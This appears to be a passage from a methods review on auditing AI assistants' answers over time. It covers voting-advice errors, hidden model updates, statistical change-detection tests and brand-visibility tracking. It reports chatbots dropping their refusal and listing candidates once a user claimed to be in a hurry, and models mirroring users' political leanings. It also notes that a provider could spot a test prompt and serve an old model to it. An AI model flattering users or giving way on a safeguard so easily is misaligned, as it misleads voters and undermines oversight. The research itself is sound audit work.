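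The objection is plausible in principle, because Anthropic said it had recently changed Claude.ai's default instructions to better handle requests for voting advice, and such changes do not apply to the API. But Anthropic said only that safeguards *may* have been inactive, which doesn't show that Claude.ai gave the right deadlines. A wrong registration date also looks more like a failure to find or read the current rules than a missing safeguard.

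The testers' reply is no more conclusive, because "comparable" can mean several things. In the experiment by Encarnación and colleagues, ChatGPT's accuracy on the website and through the API differed by only two to four percentage points, but the sources it cited hardly overlapped. If Claude behaves similarly, the testers' error rate could be about right even though a voter on Claude.ai would have read a different answer.

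A published comparison of the routes could resolve this. Distinguishing an error rate of one in three from one in five takes about 170 independent answers from each route, by the sample-size formula given earlier, and more if many of the answers are to the same few questions. The graders should not know which route an answer came from.

NPR also ran its own test, in which reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the reporters pressed, mostly by saying the voter was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. OpenAI called the experiment unrepresentative because it deliberately sought a particular response. Anthropic said that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up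 about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September.

That is one conversation in 10,000, so the companies are right that the failure is rare. It can still matter, and "I'm in a hurry" is an ordinary thing for a voter to type. The test also shows how ordinary monitoring can miss such failures. A monitor that asked only one question would have recorded five refusals, while a user who wrote one or two more messages would usually have received a list.

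Kirgis and colleagues also found that behaviour changed over the course of longer conversations. On the website, GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more often towards the end. Averaged over the whole conversation, the two models looked about the same.

### What the assistant knows about the user

The voters in NPR's test stated their politics, which may be why the independent got no list. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used random assignment to test the effect of identity. In 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six developers, the user revealed a political leaning through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The users differed only in their leaning.

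On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took a position and mirrored whatever view the user seemed to hold. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, and did not simply agree with them. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Gemma (an open model from Google, not the Gemini assistant) refused everyone. Timoneda's definition of a refusal is broader than the one most monitors use because it includes answers that discuss the subject without taking a side.

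A monitor with a blank account would probably record that Claude takes no position on abortion. That would be accurate for most users, but Claude did take a position with about a third of one group. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems took the same position with every kind of user, so a blank account would be good enough for those topics. All six went along with the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza. Opinions of shoes are presumably more like opinions of pizza than positions on Nazism, but that would need testing before anyone relied on it.

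Even a question that leaves out the user's identity may not be neutral. Researchers often measure political bias by giving models fixed questionnaires, and the results usually place the models on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that these results partly reflect the model's inference about who is asking. According to Timoneda's summary of their experiment, the models' answers became less liberal when the prompt identified the user as conservative.

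Identity cues in a question can also affect how assistants describe individual politicians. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* summarizes a study of the 2024 US election led by Sarah Cen. When questions included such cues, models attributed different traits to candidates and predicted different exit poll results. Some models' answers changed a great deal and others' only a little. Another MIT group is studying election answers that differ from user to user, but its members told the New York Times that it was too early for definitive conclusions about bias or accuracy (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

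All these experiments put the identity into the question or the conversation. Memory is harder to study, and the three comparisons of API and website answers deliberately excluded it by using logged-out browsers or temporary chats. Encarnación and colleagues describe one study that did not exclude memory. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) used 13 prompts, some of them requests for product recommendations, and found differences between the API's answers and those logged-in users received. Thirteen prompts are too few to show how large the effect is for products in general.

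A better test would give several accounts a history of marathon training and several others a history of foot pain, then use each account to ask the assistant for running shoe recommendations many times. Comparing accounts with the same history would show how much of the difference between the two groups is due to chance.

### Language and location

Whether a user gets an answer can depend on the language of the question. Timoneda cites an audit by Urman and Makhortykh (2025) in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. In the midterm test, 32% of answers to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Someone monitoring only in English would have missed this gap, although the Spanish test covered only four questions in three states and its figures combine technical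 failures with refusals.

Location usually matters less. In *Ask Again*, switching between Germany and the United States changed the lists only slightly for most prompts. Voting is an exception because the correct answer depends on where the voter lives. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tailored questions to ten US states, several of which had recently changed their election rules or faced lawsuits over them. Its publisher, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counts 2,400 prompts and answers in the dataset. A monitor of voting answers needs a separate answer key for each state, updated whenever the rules change, or it will mark correct answers wrong.

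OpenAI's API lets the monitor set an approximate location for the user, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no equivalent setting in Gemini's. Gemini can only infer the location from the internet address that sends the request. If a vendor moves its software from a server in Ohio to one in Frankfurt, the recorded answers may change even though the answers customers in Ohio see have not.

### How people phrase their questions

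The best source of realistic questions is what people have actually typed. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and collected 2,528 requests for commercial advice. The 117 they used in their experiment had a median length of eight words.

That doesn't show that people normally write eight-word questions. The team removed questions that were very specific or mentioned a place, which are often longer. The people in both collections tend to be interested in technology, and the collections were published in 2024, before the shift to longer and more personal prompts that Seer Interactive reports. The team also can't say how common shopping questions are, because it never checked how many its filter missed.

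The midterm testers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Like the Google questions Ahrefs uses, these are only a stand-in for what people ask an assistant. This matters because real questions can produce different results from tidy ones, as *Ask Again* found when it compared its researchers' own prompts with those from WildChat.

Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* draws on a panel with more than 150 million conversations. In August 2026, the panel's users sent about 650,000 prompts a week about Republicans or Democrats, and about 40,000 about the midterms. Between 70% and 85% of the people asking about these subjects used ChatGPT. Evertune sells monitoring, and the figures are only as representative as the people in its panel.

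### What a fixed prompt set can support

A fixed prompt set is good for detecting whether a service, accessed in a particular way, has changed its answers to those prompts. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) used one to find out whether Google was showing more AI-generated results or people were simply asking more of the questions that trigger them. It ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, so a change in people's habits could not explain the difference.

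The same feature makes a fixed set a poor measure of what the public hears. Suppose an assistant names Arden in 60% of answers to short, general questions about running shoes and 20% of answers to detailed questions from people with foot problems. If 30% of real questions are detailed, Arden appears in 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%, of all answers. If the share of detailed questions rises to 70%, the figure falls to 32%. The monitor's chart correctly stays flat because the assistant hasn't changed, so Arden's marketers can't use it to tell whether fewer customers are hearing about their shoes.

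To estimate how often a claim or a brand reaches users, a monitor has to weight its results by real usage:

share of answers = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each *p* is the share of answers containing the claim within one group of questions, and each *w* is that group's share of all the relevant questions people ask. A group might be detailed questions about foot pain asked in English on the free version of ChatGPT in the United States.

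As with Ranqo's combined score, the overall error rate depends on how the assistants are weighted. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude had error rates of about 10%, 25% and 33% on voting questions, which average 23% if each counts equally. That average is useful for comparing products, but an estimate of what voters read has to weight each assistant by its share of the questions. If ChatGPT received 90% of the questions and the others 5% each, the weighted rate would be about 12%. These shares are invented, but Evertune's panel suggests that the real ones are also lopsided.

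Even a perfectly weighted figure describes answers, not people. One person may ask the same question ten times, and another may stop reading before the claim appears. To report that "12% of voters received a wrong answer", a researcher would need records that link answers to individual users over a stated period, and the number of voters who never asked an assistant.

The providers hold most of these records. Anthropic could report its 0.01% because it can sample its own conversations, but outsiders can't check the figure. That may change in Europe, where the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the designation requires independent audits and data access for researchers. Usage counts by subject, language and plan would be enough to supply the weights, and OpenAI could release them without sharing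 anyone's conversations.

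## Tests for hidden changes in the service

Providers change models, instructions and filters while the product keeps its name, so a monitor can ask realistic questions exactly as users do and still compare two different systems. Providers disclose some of these changes in their documentation. Statistical tests can detect others, though most of the tests work only through the API.

### What a model's name guarantees

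A program that calls an API has to specify a model by name. Some names belong to a snapshot, a version meant to stay fixed. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version. If a monitor uses an alias, Arden's mention rate may jump overnight even though the monitor changed nothing. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release, according to its *Models overview*.

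It can be hard to tell a snapshot from an alias by its name. Anthropic used to put a date in the name of each snapshot, so claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 was a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 an alias. Since the 4.6 generation, snapshot names have had no date. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that a name like claude-sonnet-4-6 points to the newest version.

Kaplan cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API alias, a name that OpenAI can point to updated versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

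Even when a snapshot fixes the model, the software around it can change. Anthropic promises not to update a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or configuration under an existing name, but it may change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling software. If a previously stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause.

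The model behind a chat window can change while its displayed name stays the same. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to write fewer long or bullet-heavy answers, but kept the name. An assistant that writes fewer lists may name fewer brands, or name them in sentences that a monitor's software handles differently. The service may also route prompts to a different model. In March, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, but did not list it in the model menu. A monitor that sends hundreds of prompts from one paid account could trigger this switch.

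Changes to system prompts are harder to follow. OpenAI's note on the January edit to GPT-5.2 Instant gives the intended effect but not the new wording. Anthropic publishes dated versions of its core prompt, so outsiders can at least check whether that part changed on a given day.

Eventually the provider withdraws the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available API models and three for specialized variants, such as those tuned for chat. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. The original GPT-5 snapshot from August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. Notice can be shorter in ChatGPT, where it was 30 days for GPT-4.5. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March, existing conversations continued on its successors, so reopening an old conversation doesn't bring back the old model.

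### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the best-known comparison of two versions, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through the API. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of opinion-survey questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%.

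The team also measured chance variation, which many later studies neglected. GPT-3.5 gave a different opinion in June than in March on 27% of the survey questions. When the team ran each version twice, the March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions and the June version's on 7.0%. Most of the 27% therefore reflects a real difference between the versions.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique from the same year, argued that the results showed a change in behaviour, not the loss of ability that many readers took them to prove. Its clearest example is the code test. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, but the June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks that made the file invalid. Chen and colleagues later reported that when software removed the extra text, the share of programs that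 passed rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The measured decline came from the formatting, and the code itself had improved. The team still considers the formatting a problem, because the prompt asked for code only.

The critique also objected to the arithmetic test, which at first contained only primes. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so a change in the usual guess looked like a large loss of skill. When the critics tested the models on 500 composite numbers, they all did about equally badly.

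Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the drop from 84% to 51% comes from this enlarged test. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because the critics had excluded composites with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000. About two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who looked only at the last digit, calling those numbers composite and all others prime, would score about 84% on the enlarged test. GPT-4 may not have worked this way, but its March score doesn't show that it could test for primes.

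A brand monitor can make the same kind of mistake. If an assistant starts putting its recommendations in a table and the monitor's software reads only sentences, Arden's mention rate will fall even though every answer still recommends Arden.

Two snapshots also can't show when or how often behaviour changed. *ChatLog* (2023) repeated benchmark questions to ChatGPT over several months and found two notable changes, one between March and April and the other between June and July, with stable results in between.

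### Comparing two batches of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether a service has changed. The test compares two batches of answers, from different dates or providers, to check whether both could have come from the same system.

The test lines up two answers and counts the positions at which they have the same token. If each word is one token, "Try Arden or Bexley" and "Try Bexley or Arden" match in two positions out of four. The test statistic is called the maximum mean discrepancy:

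MMD = average similarity within batch 1 + average similarity within batch 2 − 2 × average similarity between the batches

Suppose two March answers match at 50% of positions on average, two April answers at 52%, and a March answer and an April answer at 45%. The MMD is 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.45, or 0.12. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero. A permutation test shows whether a value of 0.12 could be due to chance. The formula is double the penalty that *Ask Again* used for switching assistants, with a different measure of similarity.

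In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected an altered model 77.4% of the time in the median case. The alterations included quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which adjusts word choice so a provider can later recognize its own text. The test was poor at detecting the mildest form of quantization. It nearly always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but detected one between two sizes of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

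Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The answers from Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, one of its authors, co-founded the company, and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

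The method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on a chat website. For a model like GPT-5, whose weights are not public, the comparison batch has to be earlier answers from the service that someone stored. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative by Zhu and colleagues that compares one answer per prompt with typically 100 from a copy of the model on the tester's own machine. This alternative doesn't work for models whose weights the tester can't download.

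Matching tokens detects changes in wording, which may not matter to a company. A friendlier opening sentence could set off the test even if the assistant still recommended the same shoes. A test that uses Wikipedia passages, as the simulations did, could also miss a change that affects only questions about shoes. Anyone monitoring answers about shoes should run the test on their own stored answers and test mention rates separately.

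### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer, which greatly reduces the sampling needed to detect a change. If the probability that an answer begins with "Arden" falls from 50% to 45%, detecting the drop by counting takes about 1,560 answers per period. If the API reports the probabilities, a few requests are enough.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record the logarithm of each reported probability. The figures fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the team averages them over several. The statistic is:

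S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability at date 1 − mean log probability at date 2|

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in March and 45%, 35% and 20% in April. Their logarithms differ by 0.11, 0.15 and 0, so S, the average difference, is about 0.09. A permutation test again shows whether this is larger than the usual fluctuation.

The question is unrelated to shoes or anything else a provider might want to change. It still works because fine-tuning (further training on new examples) usually alters weights throughout a model. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

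The team checked 189 endpoints hourly over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. To avoid false alarms, it counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. The team found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is some evidence that OpenAI does keep its models fixed in the API.

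Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

The test also depends on the providers' cooperation. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. A provider could also recognize the letter "x" as a test and answer it with an old copy of the model, although the team thinks being discovered would hurt the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. The test misses changes that don't affect the first token, such as a shorter maximum answer.

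### Fixed control questions

The simplest test is to ask the same questions, with known answers, at every date, but this is expensive for what it detects. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a project called DailyBench gave five models a set of benchmark questions four times a day, and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found much cheaper control questions. They look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are tied, or so nearly tied that rounding decides between them. On these prompts, even a tiny change to the model has a large effect at a very low temperature. Suppose Arden and Bexley have equal scores, and an update raises Arden's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, Arden's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, too small a change to notice. At temperature 0.001, it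 rises from 50% to more than 99.9%.

The software finds such prompts without any knowledge of the model by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, then sends each prompt three times per check. If the model hasn't changed, a prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. All five prompts would do so together only about once in a thousand checks.

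The table compares the tests on models that the researchers altered slightly. Accuracy is the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Test | What it compares | Cost per year | Accuracy | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra quiz, 100 questions | correct answers | $332 | 0.88 | an answer key |
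| Model equality test | whole answers | $146 | 0.67 | stored answers |
| Token probabilities | probabilities of the first token | $0.14 | 0.92 | an API that reports them |
| Near-tied prompts | first word | $2.20 | 0.90 | control of the temperature |

The last row comes from a later experiment with nine models, and the other rows come from an experiment with five, so small differences between the last row and the others mean little. In the later experiment, running the model equality test at temperature zero raised its accuracy to 0.88, at a cost of $67 a year.

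The team also used near-tied prompts to check 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. This match is the best evidence that the method finds real changes outside the laboratory.

The team found no usable prompts on about a fifth of the 131 endpoints it searched. The method fails when a provider hides the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It also doesn't work on chat websites, because they offer no temperature setting.

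Kaplan uses control questions to measure a specific behaviour, such as whether a model accepts being shut down. To test how sensitive the questions are, Kaplan fine-tunes two small open models on medical advice, varying the harmful share from none to all. The questions reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points, but for one model the result depends on whether it reasons before answering. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, while with reasoning off they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

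This matters outside the laboratory because OpenAI periodically adjusts how long its models think by default. Shortening that time could expose a change from an earlier update, and a monitor would then date the change to the wrong day. Kaplan's result comes from a single reasoning model, so nobody knows how often this happens in commercial assistants.

None of these tests covers everything that affects an answer about shoes. If Arden's mention rate falls on the same day that a control test detects a change, the most likely cause is a change in the service. If the rate falls when the control tests detect nothing, the model probably hasn't changed, but the search results or the chat website's own instructions may have.

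### Five chatbots asked daily for a month

Most people use AI assistants through a chat window, where a monitor can't see probabilities or temperature. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) studies chatbots in this setting by repeating questions. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev gave two long prompts to five chatbot configurations through their consumer interfaces: Mistral's Vibe in Think mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, High and Max.

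One prompt listed 40 actions by US presidents from Obama to Trump's second term. The chatbot had to score each action's effect on the long-term flourishing of the US population from −5 to +5, state its confidence from 1 to 5 and give a reason in at most 100 characters. The other prompt listed 15 hypothetical reforms, such as expanding the House of Representatives, and the chatbot had to rate the size of each reform's benefit from 1 to 5.

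Every day, each chatbot received each prompt twice in a row, in fresh temporary chats. The items were in the same order for both runs, and the order changed the next day. Over the month, this produced 600 runs and 16,500 judgements. Vasilyev repeated any run in which a chatbot refused or broke the format. That is sensible for a study of judgements, but it means the scores can't show whether refusals became more common.

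The table gives the average difference between two scores for the same presidential action.

| Comparison | Difference in points |
| --- | --- |
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39; Mistral 0.55 |
| Same chatbot, consecutive days | 0.08 to 0.20 more than on the same day |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62; Mistral about 1.0 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88; the two Opus settings 0.38 |

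For every chatbot except Mistral, waiting 25 days changed a score less than switching to another company's chatbot did. Scores for the reforms followed a similar pattern. Same-day differences ranged from 0.21 to 0.43, and differences between chatbots ranged from 0.41 to 0.86.

Most of the jump between consecutive days probably comes from the new order of the items, because one more day of news could hardly change the verdict on a law from 2010. The design can't fully separate the effect of order from the effect of news, but a third run each day, with the items in a different order, would have done so.

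Obama's actions averaged +2.65, Biden's +2.04, those of Trump's first term −0.67 and those of his second −2.95. All five configurations produced this order. Two different chatbots gave the same action opposite signs in 4.3% of comparisons. Gemini's own same-day scores had opposite signs nearly as often, in almost 4% of pairs, compared with less than 1% for the Claude models. The most divisive item was the reshaping of the federal judiciary, which received scores across the whole range from −5 to +5.

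The chatbots' reasons were stable too. Vasilyev tested how well a chatbot's comments on one item could be used to identify the comments on the same item from another run. On a scale where 1 is perfect and chance would give 0.025, the scores averaged at least 0.92 when both runs came from the same chatbot and 0.80 to 0.84 when they came from different chatbots for the presidential actions.

As Vasilyev acknowledges, the scores can agree and still be wrong, because models trained on similar data may share the same errors. Claude Opus 5 also helped select the items that it later judged.

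### Three changes in the chat windows

Vasilyev found three occasions on which a chatbot's answers changed for days at a time.

| Chatbot | Measure | Usual or before | Changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 5 | length of comments | 71 characters | 83 characters |
| Sonnet 5 | score for reforms | 3.67 | 3.41 |
| Mistral | length of comments on actions | 31 characters | 90 characters |
| Mistral | size of action scores, ignoring sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
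| Mistral | confidence about actions | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Opus 5 High | actions scored zero | 0.3 to 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Opus 5 Max | actions scored zero | 0.2 to 2.5% | 14.3% |

Vasilyev asked the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026. On six days between 18 and 24 September it answered August 2026, wrote longer comments, and rated the reforms as less beneficial and less contested. On 22 September it answered January again, and its other answers were also back to normal that day. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, but here it changed together with the way the model wrote. Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. Anthropic's promise to keep models fixed covers names in the API, so it would not rule this out.

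Mistral's change had a visible cause. On 27 September the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its product. The incognito mode became "Temporary chat", and a day later the separate Think option disappeared. The documentation named the family of models behind the old Think mode but not the one behind its replacement. Mistral's comments became about three times as long, its scores became milder and its confidence fell. The average size of its action scores fell by 0.7 points, about the typical difference between two companies' chatbots. Because these changes happened in a single step, a trend line fitted to the month's data would have wrongly shown a gradual drift.

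Opus 5 gave much more neutral answers on 15, 16, 18, 19 and 21 September. Its confidence fell by about half a point, and words such as "uncertain" and "contested" appeared in about twice as many comments. Both effort settings changed together, so the cause was probably something they shared, but nobody outside Anthropic knows what it was. The change ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev kept using Opus 5. The cutoff Opus 5 reported never changed, and Anthropic's published system prompt for it shows no edits during the month.

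Vasilyev identified all three changes after the fact. The dates to compare came from the interface for Mistral and from the model's answers about its cutoff for Sonnet, so neither set depends on the scores. The five Opus days came from the scores themselves, which is a problem for any test that compares them with the other days. The five most neutral days out of 30 will be more neutral than the rest even if all the variation is chance.

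Vasilyev therefore uses a permutation test to compare all nine days before the release of Opus 5.5, rather than only those five, with all 21 days from the release onwards. The first group includes four ordinary days, which makes a difference harder to find, but 11 of the 12 measures still differ at the 5% level, and all 11 survive the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. These 11 results are not independent, because the two settings moved together. Vasilyev also chose the release date as the dividing point after seeing that the episode ended that day, so the choice is less independent than it looks. Even so, the shift is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

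For Sonnet, the test compares the six days with every other way of choosing six days out of 29. This treats the days as interchangeable, although neighbouring days may resemble each other for unrelated reasons. A stricter test would keep the pattern of the six days fixed and shift it along the calendar. With only 29 possible positions, its p-value could not fall below about 3%, far above the published values, some of which are below 0.01%. The return to normal on 22 September is more persuasive than any of these p-values.

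Mistral's change needs the least statistical support. On five of the eight measures, every day after the switch lies beyond every day before it.

Comment length was one of the clearest signals for both Mistral and Sonnet, and any monitor that stores the answers can calculate it for free. It would not have revealed the Opus episode, because the comments stayed as long as before.

### Keeping a series that others can check

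Another researcher can check a time series only if the monitor kept the right records:

- The full text of every answer, including refusals and failed attempts. Scores alone would not have revealed that GPT-4's code was failing because of formatting marks.
- The date and time of each run, since a change can last a single day.
- The exact prompt, including the order of any list in it. Vasilyev prints both prompts in full and publishes the judgements.
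- The model's name as the service displayed it, along with settings such as reasoning effort, and whether the name is a snapshot or an alias.
- The collection route, along with the account type, location and search status that Martinez recommends keeping.
- Dated copies of the provider's release notes and published system prompts, because these pages change too.

A monitor should also ask a few control questions whose answers don't depend on the news, and note any change in the interface. In Mistral's case, the seemingly trivial renaming of a menu option marked the day the system changed.

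When a provider replaces a version, the monitor needs an overlap period in which it puts the same prompts to both versions. Suppose the old version names Arden in 52% of answers during the overlap and the new one in 44%. Three months later, the new version names Arden in 40%. A chart that joins the two series would show a fall of 12 points, but eight of them come from the replacement and only four from anything that happened afterwards. The eight-point difference is an estimate, with a margin of error of about seven points either way if there are 400 independent answers from each version.

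OpenAI's notice periods leave enough time for an overlap in the API. In ChatGPT, an overlap is possible only while the old model remains in the menu, and often only paying users can select it. Vasilyev could keep using Opus 5 after its successor appeared, but could not go back to the old Mistral.

Once a provider withdraws a model, an archive preserves only the answers someone collected. Researchers can rescore those answers, correct errors in them and count things nobody thought to count at the time, but they can't ask the model a new question, reword an old one, or repeat one to check whether a surprising answer was due to chance.

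In the dispute over GPT-4, Chen and colleagues published the model's answers, so anyone can still strip the formatting from the stored code and test it again. But the critics got their best evidence by testing both snapshots on 500 new numbers, which they could do because OpenAI still offered both in 2023. OpenAI shut down the March snapshot on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June one to shut down on 23 October. Anyone who now suspects that the March version judged numbers by their last digit can check only the answers already on file.

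## Time series on companies and products

Companies that sell monitoring or marketing services have produced most of the published time series on brands. They have an interest in showing change, because customers who see it are more likely to keep monitoring, and to buy help if their results decline. The data may still be sound, but a reader has to check whether the changes over time are larger than the variation among answers to the same question asked repeatedly on a single day.

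### Four Swiss markets

Schulte and colleagues came close to making that check. From 24 January to 20 March 2026, they collected daily answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity on four Swiss markets: telecommunications, consumer electronics, sporting goods and house sales. They used eight German prompts per market, such as "Which brand makes good running shoes?", and collected 45 or 46 days of data for each market. From 21 to 25 March, they gave each assistant eight prompts per market up to ten times in quick succession.

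The brand comparison excludes house sales because only 54% of those answers named a company on the paper's list. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity for the other three markets.

| Market | Brands, consecutive days | Brands, reruns within 24 hours | Sources, consecutive days | Sources, reruns within 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer electronics | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
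| Sporting goods | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Telecommunications | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

In all three markets, the brands in two answers from the same day overlapped less than the brands in answers a day apart. A real change over time can't cause this, because it can only make answers from different days less alike than answers from the same day. Suppose an assistant names Arden, the invented shoe brand, in 60% of answers on Monday and 40% on Tuesday. Two answers from the same day agree about Arden (both name it or both leave it out) 52% of the time, while a Monday answer and a Tuesday answer agree 48% of the time. If Arden's rate had stayed the same, the two figures would be equal.

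The more likely explanation is that the two sets of answers were collected differently, the daily ones from an export of scraped web pages and the reruns with separate software. Schulte and colleagues ended the daily series on 20 March to avoid mixing API and web answers for ChatGPT. The reruns began the next day, so ChatGPT's rerun answers may have come through the API. That could explain only part of the gap, because ChatGPT's overlap in the reruns, 0.44, was about average. To explain the whole gap, its overlap in the daily data would need to have been about 0.85.

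Gemini's missing days don't explain the difference either. Gemini returned data on only 22 to 26 days per market, so it has less weight in the daily averages than in the reruns. But giving it the same lower weight in the reruns raises their average overlap by less than 0.01.

Answers that name no brand are a more promising explanation. Schulte and colleagues give a pair a score of zero if only one answer names brands, and they drop the pair if neither does. If answers that name brands overlap by 0.6 on average, the published average will be 0.49 when 10% of answers name none and 0.36 when 25% name none. The prompts include "What is the 80% rule in running?", which an assistant can easily answer without mentioning a brand, so a small difference in settings or in how much of the page the software captured could change the scores a lot. In two of the three markets, the scores were also more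 spread out in the reruns, as they would be if more pairs had scored zero.

The similarity of cited sources was about the same in both collections, which supports the team's conclusion that chance accounts for most of the daily turnover in sources. For brands, the comparison can't separate chance from drift. Doing so would take batches of ten runs, collected with the same software on several dates. The published data can also be used to compare the first days of the series with the last, which is useful because averages over consecutive days can miss a slow change. All three authors are at the University of St. Gallen, and Schulte is also affiliated with Aurora Intelligence, the source of the daily export.

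### Ranqo's 102 brands

The largest vendor series comes from Ranqo, the monitoring company that Kumar co-founded and partly owns. The series contains 102,025 answers about 102 brands, collected between March and May 2026.

Kumar's main finding is that, on each brand's first day of tracking, household names such as Nike and Stripe appeared in 73% of answers to prompts that didn't name them, compared with 44% for established mid-sized and regional brands and 11% for small brands. The differences are too large to be chance, even though the top group has only 11 brands. But Kumar assigned brands to the groups by hand, partly based on their Wikipedia articles and press coverage, which are also the kind of text that models learn from. Kumar accepts that the result measures the size of an expected effect and doesn't prove that prominence causes mentions. The result also compares brands with one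 another and doesn't show how any of them changed over time.

Kumar measured change by fitting a straight line to each brand's mention rate on unbranded prompts and averaging the slopes, using only brands with at least two weeks of data on an assistant.

| Assistant | Average change per run, in points | 95% interval | Brands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | −1.34 | −2.45 to −0.38 | 101 |
| Gemini | −1.09 | −2.80 to +0.23 | 95 |
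| Perplexity | −0.76 | −1.66 to −0.03 | 98 |
| Claude | −0.52 | −1.37 to +0.22 | 25 |
| Grok | +0.03 | −0.41 to +0.34 | 11 |

Kumar concludes that brands that do nothing tend to lose visibility slowly on ChatGPT and Perplexity, and that this "argues for active upkeep". Ranqo offers recommendations and AI-written articles for this upkeep.

The slopes look too steep to reflect a lasting decline. On first runs, ChatGPT named the tracked brand in 22% of answers to unbranded prompts. If that figure fell by 1.34 percentage points per run, it would reach zero after 17 runs, but Ranqo's brands have 34 runs on average. Brands with short series may account for much of the decline, because their slopes are the least reliable but count equally in the average.

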